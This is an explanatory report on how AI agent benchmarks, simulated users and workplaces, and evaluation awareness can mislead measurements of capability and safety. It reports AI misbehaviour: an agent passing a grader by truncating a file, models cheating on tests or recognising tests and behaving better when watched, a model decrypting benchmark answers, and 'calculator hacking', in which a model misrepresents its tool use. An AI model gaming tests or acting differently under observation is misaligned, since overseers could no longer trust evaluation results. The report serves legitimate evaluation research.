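In May 2026 the company Datacurve released DeepSWE, which is designed to address both memorisation and narrow tests. Epoch AI describes it as 113 original tasks for 91 active open-source projects in five languages. Datacurve never submitted the solutions to those projects, so the projects' public code did not contain them. Each task has a hand-written grader that checks what the program does and ignores how the code is written. Agents work without internet access.

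Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index. The Decoder reports that the change raised OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, from 65 to 76 points, putting it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. A buyer who relied on the index would have had reason to switch suppliers, although neither agent had changed.

Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, ran each of the 113 reference solutions through its own grader. All of them failed at first because Kim's computer lacked a piece of software. After Kim fixed this, four still failed, and Kim could not determine whether the tasks were broken, the tests unreliable or the supporting software out of date. Datacurve's June revision, *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), removed unreliable tests and moved grading to a clean environment. Most scores changed by a few points, though Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37%.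 Datacurve also searched the 91 projects for features that resembled its tasks and found none.

Hand-written tests can still accept wrong solutions. Yao and colleagues describe a DeepSWE task in which a test checks that one compressed file is shorter than another. One agent passed the test by cutting off the end of its file, which made the file unreadable.

DeepSWE is also small, because new tasks take skilled work to write. With its 113 tasks, a score of 70% has a standard error of 4.3 points, compared with 1.7 points for a benchmark with 731 tasks. Datacurve runs each agent four times on every task, which reduces the effect of luck but does not broaden the sample of tasks. Since the tasks are now public, developers can train on them or similar ones, which may partly explain the lower scores on MaxxBench's altered versions.

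## How do simulated workplaces and simulated people differ from real ones?

Even a test with new tasks and a sound grader can give misleading results, because the agent works in an artificial workplace. Few companies would let researchers test an agent on live systems, where a mistake could cancel a real order and the records contain confidential customer information. Benchmark builders therefore make simulated environments, which are artificial copies of workplaces or systems, and often have language models play the people in them.

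### A shop, an airline and a software firm

In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) simulated customer service at an online shop and an airline. They first designed the simplest databases, tools and rules that would still resemble real ones. GPT-4 then wrote code to generate the records, which for the shop cover 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent gets a written policy and a set of tools for looking up and changing records. Under the shop's policy, for example, customers can return or exchange a delivered order only once.

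Another model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see. In one task the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The correct outcome is to return the bottle and change nothing else. The grader checks that the final database matches this outcome and that the agent's messages contain both amounts, 54.04 and 41.64.

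Few real shoppers know their preferences as thoroughly as these simulated customers do. An exact check of the database works only if every conversation for a given task should end with the same database state, so the builders rewrote each customer's instructions until trial runs showed no remaining ambiguity. The check also misses some mistakes. For example, an agent that returns an item without asking for confirmation breaks the shop's policy but still passes.

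A worse problem is that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks, according to a finding cited in *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026). GPT-4o, the best model in the original experiments, scored 35% on the airline tasks. When the right response is to refuse a request, the database should stay unchanged, and an idle agent leaves it unchanged.

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a larger workplace, a software firm. It runs on open-source alternatives to GitHub, Google Drive, Jira and Slack, filled with both real software project data and records that the builders wrote by hand. The agent can message its colleagues, all played by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each colleague has a profile with a name, role, responsibilities and projects. The 175 tasks include coding, project management, finance and personnel work, and the agent earns partial credit for completing some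 of the steps.

The builders took their tasks from a US government database of occupations, their own work experience and brainstorming with language models. They mostly chose tasks with clear goals that a program could check, which ruled out work such as thinking up a new product. They had no budget to measure how well human professionals would do the same tasks. Building the benchmark took 20 people about 3,000 hours in total, or about 17 hours per task.

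### What builders gain and lose

Builders who run copies of the software on their own machines can keep a test unchanged for years. If they used a commercial website, a new layout could suddenly lower every agent's score. But running copies means that agents never work with the products most firms use, or with the odd ways in which firms connect and customise them. Rana and Ivanov avoid part of this problem by using Odoo, a real business system, and inventing only the records.

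Invented records protect customers' privacy, but they tend to be too tidy. Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026), in *The Era by Eon Benchmark*, describe a program that generates a whole fictional company and deliberately adds mess, such as duplicate customers and records belonging to people who have left. Over successive revisions, the average score on their realism scorecard for 23 generated companies rose from 61.8 to 97.0, and the share of records that a detector flagged as synthetic fell from 55% to zero. But the same scorecard and detector guided the revisions, so the final figures are weak evidence that the records would pass as real to an outsider or to a model looking for signs of a test.

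The builders reset the environment after each task, which lets them repeat it. Without a reset, the agent would find on its second attempt that Mei Davis had already returned her bottle. Repeated runs showed that GPT-4o solved 61% of the shop tasks on a single try but fewer than 25% on every one of eight tries. Resetting also removes the lasting consequences of a mistake. In one run of TheAgentCompany, the agent couldn't find the colleague it was supposed to ask, so it gave another user that colleague's name. At a real firm, messages might have gone to the wrong person for days.

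These simulated workplaces do not change while the agent thinks. The τ-bench database changes only when the agent uses a tool, so no flight sells out during a long conversation, and the simulated customer never gives up waiting. The main limit on the agent is a cap of 30 actions, regardless of how long they take. Gruenbaum and colleagues supply a version of their simulated company with one more day of activity, so an evaluator can at least check whether an agent is relying on the previous day's data.

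Using models in place of people saves money. In 2024, a τ-bench shop conversation cost about 38 cents for the agent and 23 cents for the simulated customer. Simulated customers are also available at any hour, and a rude or incompetent agent does them no harm.

Builders also have to make the parts of a task consistent. Rana and Ivanov use the term "artifact drift" for tasks whose instructions, starting data, reference solution and grader describe slightly different problems, usually because people wrote them separately. To prevent this, they generate all four from one mathematical description of the task. A solver finds the best possible result, such as the cheapest set of purchases that meets every deadline, and the grader accepts any final state that follows the rules and matches that result. They produced 300 tasks with about 40 hours of experts' time, and an agent that does nothing scores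 zero on all of them. The method suits purchasing and production planning, where a formula can define success, but would be hard to apply to a negotiation with an unhappy supplier.

### Nine files or 775

Most benchmark builders write a task and then collect the documents it needs, which does part of the agent's work for it. In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) measured how much this matters by building a simulated company first and adding the tasks afterwards.

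PharmaCo is a simulated pharmaceutical company based on records that a real company donated. Identifying details were removed, and the records were rewritten so that none matched a real product or person. Each of six simulated jobs gave access to certain files, and two of the jobs gave access to 775 files each. Two experts, each with more than ten years in the industry, turned events from the company's history into eight tasks, such as auditing a supplier's change and assessing a product's shelf life.

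Each expert also picked the files an agent would need for every task, but could not add, rename or summarise anything. They chose a median of nine files, about 1% of what the employee could see in the two jobs with 775 files.

Three agents, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted each task four times with everything the employee could see and twice with the files picked by each of two experts. A grader scored the 192 runs against 72 criteria. The agents met 76.7% of the criteria with the experts' files and 68.0% with all the files.

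The agents did worse with more files because they more often failed to find the evidence. They read the documents needed for a criterion 90.4% of the time with the experts' files and 72.8% of the time with all of them. Once they had read the right documents, they did about equally well in both settings, meeting 82.7% of the criteria with the experts' files and 84.2% with all the files. The pass rate can be written as

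a × p₁ + (1 − a) × p₀

where a is the share of criteria for which the agent found the evidence, p₁ is its pass rate when it did and p₀ its pass rate when it did not. With all the files, p₁ was 84.2% and p₀ about 23%. If the agents had found the evidence as often as they did with the experts' files, they would have met

0.904 × 84.2% + 0.096 × 23% ≈ 78%

of the criteria, slightly more than they actually met with the experts' files. The difference in finding evidence is therefore large enough to account for the whole gap. This calculation assumes that the criteria whose evidence agents missed were no harder than the others. If they were harder, the extra files may also have done some harm that the averages hide.

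The agents searched more when they had more files, but they still opened only a small part of them. They opened about 29 of the 775 files and records per run, compared with 15 when an expert had chosen the files for them.

One task, "validation defense", showed the opposite result. The agents found the listed evidence equally often in both settings, but the share of criteria they met was 13 points lower with the experts' files. Hua and Lian suggest that the experts had left out related records that would have helped the agents understand the evidence. If so, a small set of files can also make a task harder, even if someone with long experience chooses it.

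The choice of expert made little difference overall, since one expert's files raised the pass rate by 9.1 points and the other's by 8.2. Within a single task, however, the pass rates for the two sets of files differed by 6.6 points on average. The experts had picked different files in five of the eight tasks, and Hua and Lian attribute the difference to the experts' experience and understanding of the work. Chance is another likely cause, because each expert's files for a task produced only about 54 criterion results (six runs with about nine criteria each). If every result were an independent draw with a 77% chance of success, the pass rates for two identical sets of files would still differ by about 6.5 points on average. This estimate is rough, because criteria vary in difficulty and results from the same run are related. But chance must explain the differences in the three tasks where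 both experts picked the same files, and it may explain much of the rest.

The agents' overall ranking was the same in both settings, as the table of pass rates shows.

| Agent | All the files the employee could see | Files picked by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.5% | 85.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 65.3% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.7% | 66.7% |

Every agent's score rose, but none rose enough to change the overall ranking. Grok gained nearly 13 points and Claude about 6, so Claude's lead fell from 14.2 points to 7.7. Hua and Lian conclude that much of the lead came from Claude's ability to find evidence, which mattered less when experts selected the files. If Claude had led by only 5 points when the agents had all the files, the same gains would have put Grok first. The best agent changed in three of the eight tasks, though each of those comparisons rests on few results.

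The study covers only eight tasks from one company. The 95% interval for the 8.7-point difference runs from 1.0 to 15.6, and Hua and Lian warn that even this interval may be unreliable with so few tasks. The study cost about $18,000, mostly to pay experts to read long documents. PharmaCo is still a simulation, and nobody edits a file while the agent is working. The higher score may be the better guide for a firm that plans to hand an agent the relevant documents, and the lower score for one that plans to give it access to a shared drive.

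### Customers who are too easy to serve

The choice of model to play a simulated customer can also change an agent's score. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent on the τ-bench shop tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer model may simulate customers better, or it may have seen the benchmark in training. A reader comparing the two scores could easily mistake the 8.9-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

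In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks, then had 31 models play the same role. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models as customers, reaching 77.8% with the easiest.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues describe simulated customers as an "easy mode" for agents, and the transcripts suggest why. People wrote short messages 29% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o playing a customer, and were polite in 15% of their messages, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. A simulated customer tends to give a full name, email address and order number at once, while a person may say only that they need help with a return. People were also more likely to complain when something went wrong.

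However, simulated customers do not make every task easier. Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 shop tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, based on how often GPT-4o succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. They then repeated the tasks with people as the customers. The agent succeeded only 39% of the time with people in the United States on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated runs, but it succeeded 31% of the time with people on tasks where it had failed all five.

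Some of the second result comes from the way the tasks were sorted. Five failures in a row can happen by bad luck, and if all success rates had been equally likely beforehand, a task with five failures would have an expected success rate of 14%. Luck therefore explains part of the 31% but probably not all of it. Seshadri and colleagues summarised the mismatch with the formula

E = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

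where hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with people and with simulated customers at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. For the American participants E was 15.1 points. Their average success rate was 45.2%, only about 5 points below the 50% that the simulated customers give when the six levels count equally, so errors in opposite directions had largely cancelled out.

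The mismatch was larger for some groups, a difference that testing with a single simulated customer does not show. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white speakers of Standard American English, for whom E was 11.7, and in 39.4% of those with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, for whom E was 20.3.

Failures with simulated customers also tend to have different causes from failures with real ones. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures and 24% of the real ones. The real customers had more often misunderstood or skipped part of the task. A developer who studied only the simulated failures might work on how the agent uses its tools when real customers needed it to ask clearer questions.

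In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, the human customers often disagreed with the automatic grader about whether the agent had succeeded. They considered 71% of the conversations that the grader had failed to be successes, and a third of those it had passed to be failures or only partial successes. The customers' verdicts aren't necessarily better, since a customer may be happy with a refund that breaks the shop's rules, but a shop needs to know both verdicts.

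Researchers paid these participants to play customers with invented orders, so they lost nothing if the agent made a mistake. Their conversations are more realistic than the simulated ones but may still lack the impatience of people who want their own money back.

### Simulators built from real conversations

One response is to make better simulated users, but telling a model to behave more like a person has had mixed results. Zhou, Sun and colleagues scored simulators out of 100 for how closely they resembled people in behaviour, outcomes and ratings. The best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. When they gave GPT-5 mini a new prompt based on their findings, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

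Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, trained small models to simulate customers, using about 88,000 real technical-support chats from a telecommunications company. Volunteers who compared whole conversations rated those from the best small model almost as realistic as the real ones, and far more realistic than those from GPT-4o mini, which was prompted but not trained on the chats. But a program trained to tell real conversations from simulated ones was right 97.7% of the time, even for the best model. Each conversation could look plausible to a reader even though some behaviours were more or less common across the whole set than in real chats.

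Realistic conversation doesn't guarantee a realistic score, and a harsh simulator can be just as wrong as an easy one. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes work in which user models trained on real conversations made assistants look considerably worse, by exposing weaknesses that cooperative simulators had hidden. In the τ-bench study, four specialised models of this general kind also lowered the agent's success rate, but to below its level with real people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues think this happened because the models were bad at following the customer's instructions. One sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent.

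*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) builds simulated users from recordings of people working with coding agents. From each recording, it extracts what the user wanted, what would have satisfied them and what prompted each request. Replaying the user's original messages to a new agent would not work, because they respond to what the first agent did. For example, a complaint that the agent had saved its changes too early would make no sense if the new agent had waited. After every step by the new agent, the simulated user checks which wishes the agent has met, which have become relevant and which no longer apply, then writes a reply in the original user's style.

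They score an agent by the share of the user's goals that it meets, multiplied by

(n_real + 1) / (n_sim + 1)

where n_real and n_sim are the numbers of further messages that the real and simulated users sent after their opening request. An agent that meets 80% of the goals but needs four further messages, when the real user sent two, scores 0.8 × 3/5 = 48%. This counts the user's effort as a cost, which τ-bench does not.

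Across 89 recorded sessions, a language model judge gave the simulated replies an average of 53 out of 100 for similarity to what the real user wrote next. This was the highest score of any simulator tested, but only 2 points above the next best. Kim and colleagues also instructed one agent to avoid the actions that the real user had objected to and another to repeat them. The agent told to avoid them won 66% of the comparisons, when chance would give 50%. But in about half the replays, the simulated user asked for extra work that the real one had never requested.

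The top-ranked model for coding agents depended on how the recorded users gave instructions, for example whether they supplied details at the start or made requests as they went along. When 16 people read replays of their own sessions with three agents, 14 changed their ranking of the agents. This shows that replays can influence people's choices, but not that the new choices were better. Following the participants' later work would be more informative.

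### The Oxford trial

The best evidence on what happens when members of the public replace simulated users comes from medicine. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised trial at the University of Oxford with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday symptoms and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might cause the symptoms.

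Each participant read up to two scenarios, imagined being the patient, and had to choose a level of care and name the relevant conditions. Three groups could consult a model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and repeated the experiment with GPT-4o as the patient. They told it that it had no medical knowledge and must not invent symptoms.

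| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Members of the public using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care and worse at naming a condition. The simulated patients reproduced some of the loss in naming conditions but none of the loss in choosing care.

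The models' replies included a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations with people, partly because people left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with incomplete information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The replies listed an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, of which about a third were correct. Even when the replies included a correct condition, many participants left it out of their final answer.

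Simulated patients scored higher on average than real participants, and their results were too consistent. When choosing the level of care, they were either right in all ten conversations or wrong in all ten for 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model. Real participants with the same scenario and model gave a mixture of answers. The simulation also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. Where simulated patients did 10 points better at choosing care, people did only 2 to 3 points better, and for naming conditions there was no relationship. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios for each model.

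Medical licensing exam questions were no better at predicting the trouble people had using the models. Bean and colleagues picked 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. In some scenarios, models scored above 80% on the related questions, but fewer than 20% of the people using the models succeeded.

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and today's models are much more capable and may be better at asking for missing symptoms. The participants had no actual pain or fear, which could have made them more or less careful. The scoring also favoured longer lists of conditions, because one correct condition was enough, and participants named only 1.3 on average. None of these limitations explains why the simulated patients, who used the same models and faced the same scoring, did so much better than people.

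### Does a simulation have to be realistic?

Defenders of simulated workplaces can argue that a test needs to preserve only the features that matter for the question. Engineers leave the seats out of a model aircraft in a wind tunnel, for example, because seats do not affect the flow of air over the wings. Zhou, Sun and colleagues accept a version of this argument and recommend simulated users for quick, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons between models.

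As with contamination and faulty grading, a simulation's errors don't necessarily change which of two agents scores higher. The better agent stays ahead unless the simulation favours the weaker one by more than the real gap between them. The experts' files in WorkWorlds preserved the overall ranking, though not the ranking in every task. The human studies of τ-bench don't show whether simulated customers also preserve rankings, because each study measured human success with only one agent.

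In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users and tested four published methods for checking a simulator's quality. No method caught more than six kinds. All four missed a simulated user that favoured one agent, even though this fault changed the agents' scores and ranks. The researchers then compared six simulators on real sessions. The one that best reproduced a reference ranking of agents was not the one that behaved most like the original users. This suggests that a simulator can be useful for ranking agents without being especially lifelike, and that lifelike conversation does not guarantee a fair ranking.

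The defence is weaker when simulations are used to estimate how often an agent will succeed with the public, or to explain why it will fail. Both depend heavily on what people leave out, misread or ignore, and the simulated customers and patients lacked much of this behaviour. The gap matters less to a developer checking whether an update has broken the refund tool, because a polite customer with the order number ready can reveal the fault as well as a rude one.

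Builders also have to know in advance which features matter. The two PharmaCo experts knew the industry well and had written the tasks themselves, yet in one task their selections seem to have left out records that the agents needed. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest running the broad comparison with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. This need not be expensive. The 1,298 participants in the Oxford trial were paid £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total.

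## Do models behave in a test as they do in use?

A language model can pick up signs that a simulated workplace is artificial. The records may be too tidy, a customer may supply an order number before being asked, or a coding task may request the answer in a file called solution.py. A model's ability to distinguish a test from real use is called evaluation awareness, a term that does not imply consciousness.

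Evaluation awareness may mean that a model can identify a test when asked, that it mentions the test in its answer or written reasoning, or that it acts differently because it recognises the test. Only the third can make a test result misleading, but it is the hardest to measure.

### Sorting test transcripts from real ones

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave nine frontier models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked them whether each came from a test or from real use. The highest AUROC scores were 83% overall and 95% for transcripts of agents; guessing gives 50%. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best model still did worse than a simple human baseline.

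*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 newer models could tell evaluations from real use, based on 746 transcripts. The researchers chose up to five questions for each model, such as whether the output would go to a user or to an evaluator, because a question that worked well with one model could work badly with another. The AUROC ranged from 76% to 89%, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. But some of this apparent skill may be sensitivity to writing style. When six models judged one another's real conversations, all six rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like.

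The clearest comparison comes from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared GPT-5.2's real ChatGPT conversations with its transcripts from conventional tests. These were capability tests, such as SWE-bench, and alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. The table gives the share of transcripts that showed each sign of evaluation awareness.

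| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classifies the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model's reasoning considers how it will be graded or monitored ("metagaming") | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

The classification figures correspond to an AUROC of about 97%, higher than any in *EvalDetectBench*. The choice of tests probably explains much of the difference, since the model mostly relied on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. Many of its false alarms came from real users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

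A model that can classify a transcript as a test or real use when asked may never consider the question unprompted. Li and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition of tests, provided that the models answer honestly.

### Remarks about being tested

Developers also count how often a model mentions a test unprompted. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10% to 15% of Anthropic's behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

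These counts can change for unrelated reasons. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026, made about 30% more such remarks than Claude Opus 4.6. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the model's system card (the test report a developer publishes with a model), attributes the increase more to extra refusals and their wording than to a change in how the model reasons about tests.

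A model can also detect that it is in a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's researchers found signs in Mythos Preview's internal activity that it had considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural audit, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared the internal activity of six open models with what the models wrote. They took 16 pairs of prompts, one announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and used the average difference in a model's internal activity as a direction for scoring other prompts. In every model, the score separated real chats from questions in an honesty test with an AUROC above 70% at the best layer. At least 93.9% of each model's answers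 contained no sign that it had recognised a test, and the score barely predicted which answers contained one. The chats and test questions also differ in subject and style, so the score may partly reflect those differences.

### Why conduct is harder to test than ability

Test results are much weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use when they measure safety than when they measure capability. Most capability tests measure what a model can do, and recognising a maths exam does not make its problems easier. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an exception, in which the model recognised a web-research test and decrypted its answers. Safety tests are meant to show what a model will do when it could do otherwise, and a model that recognises the test may behave differently in use, just as a learner driver may keep to the speed limit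 only while an examiner is watching.

The size of the resulting error depends on both recognition and conduct. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate m₁ when it treats a situation as a test and m₀ when it does not. If it treats a share a of test cases and a share b of real cases as tests, and the cases are otherwise alike, the test understates misbehaviour in real use by

(a − b)(m₀ − m₁)

Suppose a model takes 99% of test cases and 5% of real cases to be tests (a = 0.99, b = 0.05). If it misbehaves in 2% of the cases it takes to be real use and 0.5% of those it takes to be tests (m₀ = 2%, m₁ = 0.5%), it will misbehave in about 0.5% of test cases and about 1.9% of real ones. If m₀ equals m₁, the two rates are the same, however good the model is at recognising tests. If the model behaves worse when it takes a case to be a test, the test result overstates the danger.

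Models also tend to recognise tests most often where safety testers most need a reliable answer. Mythos Preview did so most often in scenarios about resisting shutdown, working with high autonomy and discovering unethical information. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

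### Does recognition change what a model does?

Researchers can check whether signs of a test affect a model's behaviour by changing those signs and keeping the task the same. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn describes experiments in which researchers edited a model's written reasoning during tests for covert behaviour. Covert behaviour increased when they removed passages about being evaluated and decreased when they inserted such passages from other transcripts. The edits did not account for all of the behaviour, perhaps because deleting a remark does not remove whatever in the model produced it.

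A simpler method is to tell the model that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task designed to tempt agents into cheating, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was quick and used a single task, but it suggests that the newer model's behaviour can depend heavily on whether it recognises a test.

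The effect of recognising a test could be larger than 27 points. If Fable 5.2 already treated half of the unlabelled runs as tests and cheated in 7% of those, it must have cheated in 61% of the others to reach 34% overall. The effect could also be smaller, because a line about measuring behaviour may work as a hint to be careful.

*Value Leakage* (2026) studied how models' own values bias their answers and found that a similar notice greatly reduced the bias. The researchers concluded that the original bias was unlikely to have come from models recognising the test without saying so, since a model that had already taken the prompt for a test should not have changed its answer after seeing the notice. The result also shows that a test could badly understate this bias if the model recognised it as a test.

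There is also evidence that a model can recognise a test and still behave as usual. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models and that its internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, but has found only modest effects on its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which remarks about being tested had little effect on behaviour. It also cites an experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues in which the rate of complying with requests differed by more than 1% in only five of 25 models when they had reason to think that someone was observing their outputs. Recognising a test may even make models behave worse, as *models may behave worse when eval aware* argues from its authors' own experience.

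These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they involve different models and behaviours. The two Fable models show that an effect can be nearly absent in one version and large in the next, so developers need to measure it for each model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that Anthropic has not done this adequately. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, internal activity linked the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But the card gives little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer, or by how much.

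OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses "metagaming" for reasoning about grading or monitoring, and "oversight gaming" only when the model then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result.

To check whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, an evaluator could run the same task many times, randomly choosing which runs include a notice that it is a test and which include no notice. A third group of runs could include an equally serious notice that the work is real, to check whether any serious notice makes the model more careful. Altering the model's internal activity avoids the effects of wording, but strong alterations can damage its general performance, and Heidari and colleagues got empty answers from one model. The most direct evidence comes from comparing a model's behaviour in the test with its behaviour after release.

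### Tests built from real conversations

Williams and colleagues try to remove the cues by building tests from real conversations. They take a conversation between a user and an earlier model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then count how often the replies contain each kind of misbehaviour. After release, the same graders score the new model's real conversations, so the developer can check how well the test rates predicted the real ones.

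The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four ChatGPT releases, all from users who allowed such use and with identifying details removed. When they rebuilt GPT-5.2's conversations in this way, each of the three signs of evaluation awareness in the earlier table occurred at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of its rate in real use.

Agents are harder to test this way because a saved conversation does not preserve the files and websites the agent used, and running an unreleased model on live systems is too risky. The researchers therefore had another language model imitate the agent's tool replies. They gave that model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool replies and read-only access to network services.

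To check how realistic the result was, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real continuation and a simulated one and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. The researchers had adjusted the simulator over several rounds to do well on this check, though they also strengthened the check along the way. A different judge might still find flaws. OpenAI has since run GPT-6 Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

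Developers can also check the realism of their own tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model Beam mentions being tested in safety evaluations and in deployment. The rates were similar except in an evaluation of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into breaking its rules. The report cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

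Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, proposes filtering descriptions of specific tests out of pretraining data, but acknowledges that the case for this still rests heavily on intuition. Filtering also would not remove cues in the test itself, such as an exam-style question.

### Forecasts and behaviour after release

Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 before looking at the data from real use, although they had improved the method after the model's release. They also made retrospective forecasts for earlier models. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted a rise or fall 84% of the time. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that led earlier models to misbehave, cover only some of these categories. In those categories, the existing tests predicted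 the direction correctly 54% of the time and the simulation 92%. This doesn't show that the existing tests did worse because models recognised them, since the tests' deliberately difficult prompts are also unrepresentative of normal use.

Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a forecast can get a high correlation just by reflecting that some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than assuming the previous model's rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but no more accurate overall. It was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories where rates changed substantially, and a developer most needs to know about those changes before release.

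The largest prediction error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. Most of the error remained, so it came mainly from differences between the simulated and real software, not from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

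Outside evaluators have no access to a company's private conversations, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When used to predict which of two models would misbehave more often, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

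Ordinary conversations also provide little evidence about rare, disastrous failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Developers still need artificial scenarios to look for such failures, even though models are more likely to recognise those scenarios as tests.

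## Which organisational constraints do benchmarks leave out?

A simulated workplace can look real to a model and still lack the rules and people that limit what an employee may do. Most benchmarks give the agent a clear goal, the information it needs and permission to do whatever the task requires. Employees often have to get these from other people, or manage without them.

### Technical and organisational difficulty

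*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) separates the technical difficulty of a task from its organisational difficulty. Technical difficulty is what remains when the worker already has the goal, the inputs and the authority to act. Organisational difficulty arises when the worker must get those from others or fit the task around other people's work. In one example, a personnel officer must determine employees' service dates after a merger. The calculation may be trivial, but the answer could depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant and a benefits administrator. These sources may conflict, and some of the information may be confidential.

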